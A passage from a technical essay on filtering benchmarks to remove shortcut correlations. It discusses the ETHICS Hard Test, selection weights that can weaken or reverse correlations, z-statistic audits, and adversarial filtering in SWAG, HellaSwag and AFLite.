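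*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) criticizes an earlier study for using 100 random 80/20 splits on small and very uneven datasets about how warm or cool people want to be. In some cases the results ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.75, and it was hard to tell why. The paper recommends leaving out one participant at a time to show which people a model gets wrong. Leaving out one item at a time in a benchmark filter would also give a result for every item, but with only one prediction per item, each error count could only be 0 or 1.

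### The filtration of the ETHICS dataset

A filter can also get graded scores without extra predictions by recording how wrong each prediction was. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) did this for ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about everyday moral judgements, covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model classifies whether something the narrator did was clearly wrong.

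Their filter used two small language models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, which are compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They trained both on 80% of the candidates, tested both on the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. Each candidate ended up with one test loss from each model, which implies that the five test sets did not overlap and that the procedure was ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with n = 5 and m = 4.

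Hendrycks and colleagues averaged each candidate's two losses, ranked the candidates, and put those with the highest loss into a "Hard Test" set. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label. It is 0.01 if p is 0.99, about 0.7 if p is near 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. An error count from a single prediction would treat probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 as opposite results, although their losses are almost the same. It would also treat 0.51 and 0.99 as equally good.

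The 2021 filter could have used losses too, because logistic regression also outputs probabilities. Losses use more of the information in each prediction, but they depend on how well calibrated the probabilities are. A classifier that is often overconfident will give some items a very high loss for reasons particular to that classifier. Repeating the predictions with different training sets tests more directly whether an error recurs.

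The two filters also differ in what their classifiers can learn. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa read the whole scenario, so they are weak but not insufficient. A high loss can mean that an example lacks shortcuts or is difficult for a small language model. The results on commonsense morality, where guessing scores 50%, suggest that the filter's effect depended on the model.

| Model | Normal Test set | Hard Test set |
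|---|---|---|
| Average of word representations | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% | 66.0% |

BERT-base lost almost 38 percentage points, whereas GPT-3 lost only seven and had the best score on the Hard Test set. GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt and did not train on the dataset, so it had little chance to learn the dataset's shortcuts. But BERT-base is also very similar to one of the filter's models, so the same examples may be difficult for both. These scores are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

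The drop between the two sets also overstates the effect of filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the hardest candidates, drew the normal Test set from the rest, and then checked its labels further. That set is therefore probably easier than a random sample of all the candidates.

### Keeping near-duplicates in the same fold

A held-out test only works if the training folds contain no near-duplicates of the test item. Otherwise, the classifier can label the item by its resemblance to a near-duplicate, much as if it had trained on the item itself. The item then looks solvable through shortcuts when the classifier actually relied on the near-duplicate.

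Near-duplicates with different labels have the opposite effect. Workers wrote the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS in pairs, with one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and a similar one in which the narrator does not. A classifier trained on one scenario will tend to give the other the same, incorrect label. This error depends on whether the other scenario was in the training data, so the item might look easier after another shuffle.

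The solution is to group related items before splitting and assign each group to a single fold, as Xu and Gao did with runs of the same task. Some ETHICS tasks score a model on sets of related examples, and for these the filter ranked whole sets by average loss. This kept each set together in the final selection, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention whether they also kept sets together when they split the data for training and testing.

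Synthetic generators can produce many exact duplicates, especially when the items are small. In the clique task, the generator attaches two four-node cliques to different nodes of a base graph. Tolmachev and colleagues chose between 5 and 20 nodes at random, which must refer to the base graph, since two separate cliques already need eight nodes. There are only 34 different graphs with five nodes, and ten ways to choose two of the nodes, so a five-node base allows at most 340 different results. If 5,000 of the 200,000 candidates had a five-node base, more than nine in ten of those 5,000 would be copies.

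Such copies may have different node numbers, so comparing the files line by line can miss them. The designer needs to test whether two graphs have the same shape, which is quick for graphs this small. Deleting the extra copies before splitting is then the simplest option. Grouping them would protect the error counts, but the finished benchmark could still have copies in both its training and test sets, and a model could get those test items right by memorization.

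### Settings that the 2021 paper leaves open

Tolmachev and colleagues give neither n nor m. They mention ten-fold cross-validation only for testing the finished models. The word "overlapping" suggests that m was at most n − 2, since test sets do not overlap when each contains a single fold. Without n and m, the size of the pool is uncertain. With five predictions per candidate, for example, from 26,000 to about 100,000 triangle candidates could have had at least one error.

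The paper also does not state whether the logistic regression used regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. A common form adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss:

average loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here n is the number of features, as in the earlier formula for logistic regression, not the number of folds. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero. If λ is too large, the baseline ignores weak shortcuts, so the filter misses the items whose labels they predict. If λ is zero, a rare pair of degrees can get a large weight based on only one or two graphs, and cause errors on test graphs with the same pair. The penalty also makes classifiers from different rounds more alike, which pushes error counts towards zero or the maximum.

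The first place to look for these settings is the folder of dataset-creation scripts in Fujitsu Laboratories' public repository, which has its own instructions. Anyone who rebuilds the filter with other values could publish n, m and λ along with the number of candidates at each error count, because two filters with the same baseline accuracy can produce very different counts.

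## Why keeping missed items weakens a correlation, and when it reverses it

Once every candidate has an error count, a designer has to decide how many to keep at each count. Selecting too mildly leaves the shortcut in place, while selecting too harshly reverses the correlation, which gives models a shortcut in the opposite direction.

### The 2021 selection rule

Tolmachev and colleagues drew their 11,000 training and test graphs from the 200,000 candidates, favouring graphs that the baseline mislabelled at least once. They do not report the sampling weights, so it is unclear how many of the selected graphs the baseline had always labelled correctly. They write only that they selected "mostly" items that the baseline could not solve, and that this "presumably" leaves only the features related to the task.

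The two labels seem to have stayed equally common after filtering, since two of the tested graph neural networks gave every graph the same label and both scored exactly 50.0%. Filtering does not guarantee this balance. If the baseline misses more graphs with triangles than without, a rule that favours missed graphs will also favour the answer "yes", so it is safer to sample each label separately.

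### How selection changes one correlation

Suppose that a shortcut gives the right label for a share p of the candidates. It might be the rule "answer yes if the graph has many edges". The designer keeps every candidate on which the shortcut fails and a random fraction w of the others. The shortcut is then right for this share of the filtered set:

agreement after filtering = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 candidates with p = 0.87, the accuracy of the 2021 baseline on triangles.

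| w | Kept, shortcut right | Kept, shortcut wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 130 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 435 | 130 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 218 | 130 | 63% |
| 0.149 | 130 | 130 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 44 | 130 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 130 | 0% |

Agreement reaches one half when the designer keeps equal numbers of both kinds, which happens at

w = (1 − p) / p

This is about 0.15 for the triangle task and 0.21 for the clique task, where p was 0.825. The filtered set then contains a fraction 2(1 − p) of the candidates. From 200,000 candidates, that would be 52,000 triangle graphs or 70,000 clique graphs. Both are several times what the benchmark needed, so Tolmachev and colleagues had enough candidates to balance the baseline's successes and failures.

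The same arithmetic describes how a shortcut can enter a dataset. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models a biased author who draws examples from a pool where a feature, such as the word "amazing", occurs equally often with both labels. The author associates the feature with one label and rejects a fraction r of the examples that have the feature and the other label. The associated label then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples with that feature. Collecting more examples from the same author does not change this share.

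An author would have to reject 85% of the unexpected examples to create a correlation of 87%. A filter with w = 0.15 removes that correlation by discarding 85% of the expected examples.

### When the correlation reverses

At w = 0, the shortcut is wrong for every item in the filtered set, so the opposite rule is right for every item. If graphs with many edges usually contained triangles before filtering, the ones that remain contain none. A model that trains on this set can learn the opposite rule as easily as it could have learned the original shortcut, which was right for only 87% of items before filtering.

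Selecting mostly missed items can therefore reverse the correlation. If a shortcut fails on 80% of the finished benchmark, predicting the opposite label is correct 80% of the time. The shortcut has no predictive value only when it fails on half the items.

The count is slightly more complicated when each candidate has several predictions. In the earlier invented example, the baseline always misses 10% of the candidates, misses another 6% half the time and always gets the rest right. With two independent predictions each, 11.5% of the candidates have two errors, 3% have one and 85.5% have none. Candidates with one error also have one correct prediction, so they do not favour either direction and the designer can keep them all. To balance the rest, the designer can keep every candidate with two errors and about 13% of those with none, which makes the two groups equal in size. If the designer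 instead keeps only candidates with at least one error, just 10% of the baseline's recorded predictions for the filtered set are correct, which is still an almost complete reversal.

A reversed correlation does little harm in a set used only for final testing. Gururangan and colleagues built such a set, SNLI-hard, from the SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Researchers usually train on ordinary SNLI, where the correlation is not reversed, so a model that relies on the shortcut will do badly on SNLI-hard. *Learning from Failure* (2020) uses the same construction for images, such as handwritten digits whose colour usually indicates the digit. Its "bias-conflicting" test set leaves out every image that the shortcut would label correctly.

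A reversed correlation becomes a problem when model developers can learn about the reversal. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes how this happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its makers rearranged an older dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question would differ between training and testing. The answers turned out to be roughly inverse, so a type of question answered mostly "yes" in training was answered mostly "no" in the test.

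Most published methods for VQA-CP used this knowledge, on purpose or by accident. The benchmark had no official validation set, so almost all researchers tuned their models on the test set, which rewarded any method that inverted its guesses. The paper tested some deliberately crude methods. One of them ignored the image and drew answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question, and it beat the best published results on some question types.

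Developers could exploit VQA-CP only if they knew about the inversion or tuned on the test set. A filtered benchmark whose training and test items come from the same pool, like the 2021 graphs, is easier to exploit because any reversed correlation is already in the training set, where an ordinary model will learn it.

### Why one weight for all candidates is not enough

The formula treats the baseline as a single rule that is equally reliable in every cell. Real baselines are more reliable in some cells than in others, so a single weight leaves some correlations in place and reverses others.

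Suppose two cells each hold 1,000 candidate graphs. In cell A, 95% of the graphs contain a triangle, and in cell B, 70% do. The baseline does best by answering "yes" in both cells, which is right 82.5% of the time. The formula gives w = 0.175/0.825 = 0.212. The designer keeps all 350 missed graphs and 21.2% of the others.

| | Cell A | Cell B | Both cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates with a triangle | 950 | 700 | 1,650 |
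| Candidates without | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Kept with a triangle | 202 | 148 | 350 |
| Kept without | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Accuracy of the old baseline | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 80% | 67% | 72% |

The old baseline falls to exactly 50%, but its features still predict the answer. A triangle remains the more likely answer in cell A and is now the less likely answer in cell B. A new classifier trained on the filtered set with the same features would keep answering "yes" in cell A, switch to "no" in cell B, and score about 72%.

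The example starts with far more graphs with triangles than without, unlike the 2021 candidates. Adding two mirror-image cells, in which 95% and 70% of the graphs have no triangle, would balance the labels without changing any accuracy in the table.

The old baseline's failure therefore shows only that one way of using its features no longer works, and the features may still carry information. To find out whether another way works, the designer has to train a new baseline on the filtered set and test it on held-out filtered items. This takes only one more round of cross-validation. Tolmachev and colleagues report their baseline's accuracy on the unfiltered candidates but not after filtering.

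Computer scientists knew of this effect long before it was used to build benchmarks. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) used it to prove that if a learning method can always do slightly better than guessing, several of its classifiers can be combined into a highly accurate one. After training a first classifier, his procedure flips a fair coin before choosing each new example. On heads, it draws examples until the classifier gets one right, and on tails, until the classifier gets one wrong. The classifier is therefore right half the time on these new examples, as it would be with w = (1 − p)/p.

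Schapire trained a second classifier on these examples. By assumption it still beats guessing, so it must have learned something the first one missed. He trained a third on the examples where the first two disagreed, and the three then voted. If each has an error rate of at most a on its own examples, the vote has an error rate of at most 3a² − 2a³, which is 8.1% when a = 17.5%.

Schapire wanted the second classifier to succeed, whereas a benchmark designer hopes it will fail. His proof assumes a learner that beats guessing on any selection of examples. An insufficient baseline fails this condition if every cell contains both labels, because a designer can then weight the examples so that the baseline has nothing to learn. Some filters approach such a selection over several rounds of retraining the baseline and filtering.

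### Separate weights for each cell

In the example, the designer can remove both correlations by applying the formula within each cell. The weight for graphs with a triangle is 50/950 = 0.053 in cell A and 300/700 = 0.429 in cell B. This leaves 50 graphs of each kind in cell A and 300 of each in cell B. Knowing the cell no longer helps predict the label, so no classifier limited to these features can be expected to beat 50% accuracy.

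The result has 700 graphs, the same number as with the single weight. Both methods keep all 350 missed graphs and 350 others, and differ only in which others they keep, so the better balance requires no extra candidates.

It does change the mix of items. Cell A held half of the candidates but now holds only one-seventh of the benchmark, because it had so few graphs without a triangle. If cell A contains the large graphs, the benchmark will consist mostly of small ones. To make the cells equal again, the designer would have to cut cell B to 50 graphs of each kind as well, leaving 200 graphs instead of 700.

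Zhang and colleagues accepted this kind of drawback for the balanced version of their logic puzzles, which kept the original distribution of rule counts. This was feasible for a single feature, but balancing several together soon becomes difficult.

This problem is extreme with the 2021 features, which are so detailed that many of the larger graphs probably have a cell to themselves. Such a cell has only one label, so the formula would give its graph a weight of zero. One solution is to use broader cells, such as all graphs with the same number of nodes and edges, but these might miss shortcuts in the finer counts.

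The designer can instead use the baseline's output probabilities. Suppose a baseline trained on other folds gives an item's correct label a probability of q. The designer always keeps the item if q is at most one half, and otherwise keeps it with probability (1 − q)/q. The chance of keeping an item is 5% if q is 0.95, 43% if q is 0.7, and 96% if q is 0.51.

If the probabilities match the true shares in each cell, this rule gives exactly the weights for separate cells. A logistic regression may not match them, because a weighted sum cannot represent every combination of features. The re-audit also checks for this, especially if the designer uses a more flexible classifier than the one used for filtering.

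### A statistical test for single features

Text datasets can have tens of thousands of features, one for each word, so dividing the data into cells is impractical. Gardner and colleagues instead test each feature separately. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, taken alone, provides any information about the label. They argue that language understanding should be a competency problem because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. For example, "amazing" can appear in a negative review when it is negated or used sarcastically.

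Their test compares how often a feature goes with a label with how often it would do so by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items that have the feature, p̂ is the share of those items that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is one-third. A large z means the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

With 28,000 words to test, some would look like artifacts by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate of false alarms, here 1%, by the number of tests. With this correction, a word needs a z of about 5 to count as an artifact. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if it appears with one label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

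The test flagged many common words that correlate only slightly with a label, such as "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" and "near" with entailment. Such words can still influence a model. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI, comparing the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The model gave each label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability on its high-z words than on its low-z words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

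They also used the test to examine an earlier filter, which had selected "ambiguous" SNLI examples, those for which a model's confidence in the correct answer fluctuated during training. These examples had far fewer artifacts than a random sample of SNLI of the same size. The samples must be the same size because z depends on the number of items. Deleting 76% of a dataset at random would leave every correlation about as strong as before but roughly halve each feature's z.

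Other researchers have since used the test as an audit. *CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark of commonsense knowledge, reports 83 artifacts among 3,852 words, after leaving out words that occur fewer than 20 times.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) disputes the premise that every correlation with a single feature is equally suspect. It argues that such correlations differ in kind, and that those without a causal link to the label are especially troubling because they often do not carry over to other settings.

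### How z-filtering works

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used the test as a filter. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write new premises and hypotheses with labels, and then rejected items that would strengthen a correlation. Their features included single words, pairs of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the prediction of an insufficient baseline, a hypothesis-only classifier.

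The filter builds the dataset in batches.

1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. For each label, find the 20 features with the highest z in the dataset so far.
3. Take a new batch of candidates. Reject each one that has any of the 20 features for its own label, and add the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidates remain.

Suppose "nobody" is one of the 20 features most associated with contradiction. The filter rejects new contradictions that contain "nobody" but can still accept entailments and neutral items that contain it. These additions lower the correlation until "nobody" drops out of the 20, and the filter can then accept contradictions containing it again. This feedback makes a complete reversal much less likely than it would be under a fixed rule that keeps only missed items.

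The filter rejected about 85% of the items from a GPT-2 generator trained on SNLI, which suggests that the generator had learned the dataset's shortcuts along with the task. Wu and colleagues then adjusted the generator to produce fewer items that the filter would reject, and combined its filtered output with a filtered version of SNLI.

In the original SNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier's prediction had a z of more than 400 for each label. In the final dataset, the highest z for any feature was about 17. The final dataset has 928,000 items and the original has 549,000, so a smaller sample cannot explain the drop.

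A z of 17 is still well above the threshold of about 5, but how strong a clue it indicates depends on how common the feature is. If the hypothesis-only classifier answers "contradiction" for a third of the items, a z of 17 means that those answers are right about 35% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, which makes them a very weak clue. The phrase "York Yankees" also has a z of about 17 for contradiction, but a phrase that occurs in only about 145 items can reach that value only if all of them are contradictions. The filter can therefore leave strong clues in place if they are rare.

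Wu and colleagues trained BERT on several versions of the data. The table gives its accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test and on SNLI-hard.

| Training data | Items | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered SNLI alone | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Filtered SNLI and generated items, cut to the original size | 549,000 | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| Filtered SNLI and generated items, all | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

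Filtering the original data alone did not help on SNLI-hard, and it lowered the score on the ordinary test by more than five points. The gain came only with the generated items. Another comparison used two training sets of 1.1 million items, each combining the full original SNLI with generated items. BERT scored 81.8% on SNLI-hard when the generated items were z-filtered and 81.5% when they were not, a gap smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

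The improvement was larger on HANS, which tests whether models assume entailment whenever two sentences share many words. BERT's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 67.7% when Wu and colleagues trained it on a filtered and extended version of MNLI instead of the original. Stronger models gained less. RoBERTa-large, for instance, improved from 75.7% to 78.7% on HANS with one such version. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

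### Features that predict only in combination

Two features can determine the label together even if neither predicts it alone, so balancing features one at a time can miss this. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example using a tiny dataset of positive and negative phrases.

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
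| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so every z is zero and a logistic regression on single words would learn weights of zero. Each pair of words still determines the label, so a model that has only memorized the pairs gets all four phrases right. But it may label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing pairs of words as well, then groups of three, and so on, eventually destroys the task. If "very good" were positive in half the examples and negative in the other half, nobody could learn its meaning from them. A dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains nothing to learn. They leave open whether any level of balancing can remove all the shortcuts and still preserve the task.

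The graph tasks avoid part of this dilemma because their shortcut features don't fully determine the label. After a designer balances every combination of degree counts, a model can still distinguish two graphs with the same counts. For example, it can tell the cycle of seven nodes from the triangle with a cycle of four by looking for the triangle. Shortcuts in text can't be separated as cleanly, since any word may contribute to the meaning.

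The weakness remains for combinations that involve something outside the feature list. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. The two code words together revealed the label, but neither did alone. A classifier given only one of the sentences cannot detect this pattern, but a model that reads both can use it to get every answer right.

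They found a milder version in the real dataset. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that one word, the classifier solved 15% of the items that had seemed hard.

The triangle benchmark could contain a similar gap. Its generator deletes edges from triangles until at most one triangle is left, which may also change the number of four-node cycles. Degree counts do not determine that number. The two graphs in the same seven-node pair have identical degree counts, but only the one with the triangle has a four-node cycle. If these cycles were more common with one label, a re-audit with the 2021 features could score 50% even though the shortcut remained.

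## Filtering in rounds with retrained classifiers

Tolmachev and colleagues' filter scores every candidate once and then makes its selection. The best-known earlier filters worked in rounds. In each round, researchers trained a new classifier on the current dataset and then changed the dataset, whereas a round of cross-validation only shifts the folds. Retraining lets a filter find correlations that the last change left behind or created. But some of these filters also gave their classifiers enough information to solve the task itself.

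### Replacing wrong answers in SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a benchmark of 113,000 questions about everyday events. For example, one question describes a woman sitting down at a piano on stage and offers four endings for what she does next. The right ending usually comes from a real video caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Any difference in style between people and the language model is therefore a shortcut.

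To remove such differences, they generated 1,023 wrong endings for each question and let a filter choose nine.

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In each test question, take two wrong endings that the classifier found less convincing than the real one, and swap them for unused endings that it finds more convincing.
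4. Repeat with a new split and a retrained classifier until its accuracy stops falling.

This filter keeps every question and its right answer and changes only the wrong answers. It needs many wrong answers to choose from, which a yes-or-no task about graphs does not have.

The classifier combined four small models of style. One used sentence lengths and the probabilities a language model assigned to the text, and the other three used the words of the second sentence in different ways. The classifier comes close to an insufficient baseline because style should not determine what happens next, but the probability of an ending given its context may partly reflect whether the ending makes sense.

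The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. It dropped substantially only after the filter included the other three models as well as the model of lengths and probabilities. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and the best model tested reached 59.2%. Zellers and colleagues expected subtle artifacts to remain, because their filter used only stylistic features.

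### From SWAG to HellaSwag

BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, where chance is 25%, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled.

They then ran the filter again with BERT-Large as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original generator, BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, however often the filter replaced endings. On endings from GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, it fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the candidates it receives, so it could not lower the accuracy further when nearly all of the original generator's endings looked machine-written.

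The new benchmark, HellaSwag, used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter. It has 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%, still the best result of any model tested. The best earlier model on SWAG dropped from 59% on that benchmark to 33.3% on HellaSwag.

The filter also selected some answers that were labelled wrong but could pass as right. Right after filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the questions from video captions, but people scored only 60%. Over several rounds, workers then replaced wrong endings that seemed realistic, until human accuracy reached 94%. BERT's accuracy rose as well, so some of the apparent difficulty had come from bad questions. Any filter that favours items a classifier gets wrong will also favour mislabelled items. The 2021 graphs avoid this problem because a program computes their labels.

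### HellaSwag's validity in 2025

Zellers and colleagues estimated that models would need a billion GPU-hours of training to match people on HellaSwag unless algorithms improved. By 2025, Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 92%.

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, tested whether such scores measure common sense. They removed the question and gave ten models little more than the four endings. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 still got about 70% right, far more than BERT-Large did in 2019 with the question included.

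The models may have memorized a benchmark that had been public for years. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong. Their argument is convincing for small models but weaker for large ones. More than half of the unchanged answers from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model were wrong, compared with about one in 25 of Qwen's.

Another possible explanation is that many wrong answers contain nonsense. Chizhov and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 validation questions. It found nonsense in at least one wrong answer in 84.5% of them, and in the right answer in 1.5%. Having three wrong answers per question explains only a small part of this gap. Claude also knew which answer was meant to be right, which may have influenced its judgement. Still, the result fits how the benchmark was made, with a 2018 language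 model writing the wrong answers and people writing the right ones. BERT could not detect many of these flaws, but newer models can.

Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of 1,525 questions. They removed faulty questions and any that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly when shown only the endings. The smaller models then scored below chance on the endings alone, because this filter tends to remove the questions these models get right and keep the ones they get wrong.

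In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues built 11,200 test cases using seven kinds of question variants and found that some variants led language models to answer incorrectly.

### Deleting whole items with AFLite

In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) wanted a filter that worked on human-written questions, without a generator to supply replacements. Their benchmark, WinoGrande, asks what a word in a sentence refers to. In one sentence, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so he had less time to get ready for school. "He" is Robert, but replacing "less" with "more" would make it Samuel. Workers wrote the questions in such pairs, called twins.

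The filter, AFLite (short for lightweight adversarial filtering), deletes whole items.

1. Train a large language model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part.
2. Use the trained model to turn every remaining item into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents it.
3. Split the items at random many times. For each split, train a linear classifier on the embeddings in one part and use it to label the items in the other.
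4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the k items with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below a threshold τ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the remaining items. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

The predictability score is one minus an item's error rate, so it carries the same information as an error count with a known number of predictions. AFLite differs by computing new scores after every deletion. This takes little compute because the embeddings never change, so AFLite trains only linear classifiers in each round. SWAG's method has to retrain its full classifier every time.

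For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues made the embeddings with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. They trained 64 logistic regressions per round, each on 10,000 questions, and set k to 500 and τ to 0.75. Filtering reduced the dataset from about 47,000 questions to 12,282, which implies roughly 70 rounds and 4,500 logistic regressions.

They compared the result with a random-removal control and with a filter based on associations between single words and answers. They measured the KL divergence between the two answers' embeddings along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random removal, 2.42 after the word filter and 0.12 after AFLite. This confirms that AFLite's effect did not come just from making the dataset smaller. However, AFLite chose its deletions using the same embeddings,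 so the drop is not independent evidence that the shortcuts were gone.

Deleting questions individually also split up many twins, leaving about a third of the remaining questions without their partner. The questions in a complete pair have almost the same words but opposite answers, so the words they share favour neither answer. A filter that kept or deleted twins together would have preserved this balance.

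### AFLite's objective and its approximation

Le Bras and colleagues later gave the method a theory. Let D be the full dataset and n the smallest acceptable number of items. The ideal filter finds

S* = the subset S of D, with at least n items, for which R(S) is lowest

Here R(S) is the accuracy that classifiers using the chosen features can be expected to reach on held-out items of S, after training on the rest of S. It equals the average predictability score:

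R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ p(i, S)

Here |S| is the number of items in S, and p(i, S) is the chance that a classifier labels item i correctly after training on a random part of S that excludes i.

Finding S* exactly is impractical because there are too many subsets to check. A dataset of 1,000 items has about 10^299 subsets of size 500. We also cannot judge the items separately, because p(i, S) depends on which other items are in S. Deleting one item changes the training sets for the others, which can raise or lower their scores.

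AFLite is greedy: it makes the deletion that looks best at the moment without considering the effect on later rounds. It also never restores an item, even if the correlation that led to its deletion later disappears. Le Bras and colleagues mention that a filter could look ahead by retraining without an item before deciding to delete it. They found the greedy version, which needs less computation, good enough and left comparisons with other strategies to later work.

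### How retraining finds leftover and reversed correlations

In the earlier example with two cells, filtering with a single weight brought the original baseline down to 50% but left a correlation in each cell. The most predictable graphs for a retrained classifier would be the cell A graphs with triangles and the cell B graphs without them, so a second round should remove some of these.

The number of items deleted per round determines how close such a filter gets to balancing the items a shortcut gets right with those it gets wrong. Suppose a shortcut is right for 870 items and wrong for 130, and each new classifier learns whichever rule is right more often. If the filter deletes ten items per round, 130 of each kind remain after 74 rounds. Neither rule then beats chance, so the scores fall below the threshold and the filter stops.

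If the filter deletes 100 items per round, it overshoots. After eight rounds, 70 items follow the shortcut and 130 break it. The next classifier learns the opposite rule, so the filter deletes 100 of the 130, leaving 70 and 30. In the tenth round it deletes all 70 and stops, because fewer than 100 items reached the threshold. The remaining 30 items all break the shortcut, so the shortcut has completely reversed. A designer can prevent this by keeping k small compared with the number of items expected to remain, or by setting a sensible minimum size. WinoGrande's k was about 4% of its final size.

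### A synthetic test with concentric circles

The shortcuts in real datasets are not known in advance, so Le Bras and colleagues also tested AFLite on data in which they had planted one. They placed points of two classes in concentric circular regions, with four degrees of separation. A straight line cannot divide these classes, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel can, because it can draw curved boundaries.

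They then gave every point some extra features. For 75% of the points in each class, these features came from a distribution specific to that class and so revealed the label. For the rest, the extra features were random noise. A linear classifier could now do well using only the extra features. AFLite deleted one point at a time, with 128 random splits per round. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering, and chance is about 50%.

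| Separation of the classes | Linear, before | Linear, after | Curved, before | Curved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

The linear model fell almost to chance, while the nonlinear model lost 6 to 13 points. Some loss was to be expected because the nonlinear model had also benefited from the planted features.

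This is good evidence that the loop works when the classifier cannot do the real task. The test favoured AFLite because a linear classifier cannot learn circles from coordinates. But with embeddings from a large language model, a linear classifier may be able to do much of the real task.

### Results on natural language inference

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI with three sets of embeddings. The weakest came from ESIM, an older inference model that uses GloVe word vectors, and the others came from BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy for the full dataset, a random-removal control and the three filtered versions.

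| | Full SNLI | Random removal | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa fell by 30 points on the version filtered with its own embeddings. The control lost only about four points, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. These models date from 2018 and 2019, and the figures are now useful mainly for comparing filters.

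A simpler filter, which used one model and deleted all the items in a single pass, left a dataset of the same size on which RoBERTa scored 72.1%. RoBERTa scored ten points lower on AFLite's dataset, which is the most direct evidence for filtering in rounds. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, though, because AFLite also averages over many classifiers.

The hypothesis-only score fell substantially but was still 48.5%, so some leakage probably remained. The amount is hard to tell because the filtered set has many more neutral items than contradictions, so always guessing "neutral" would score more than one-third.

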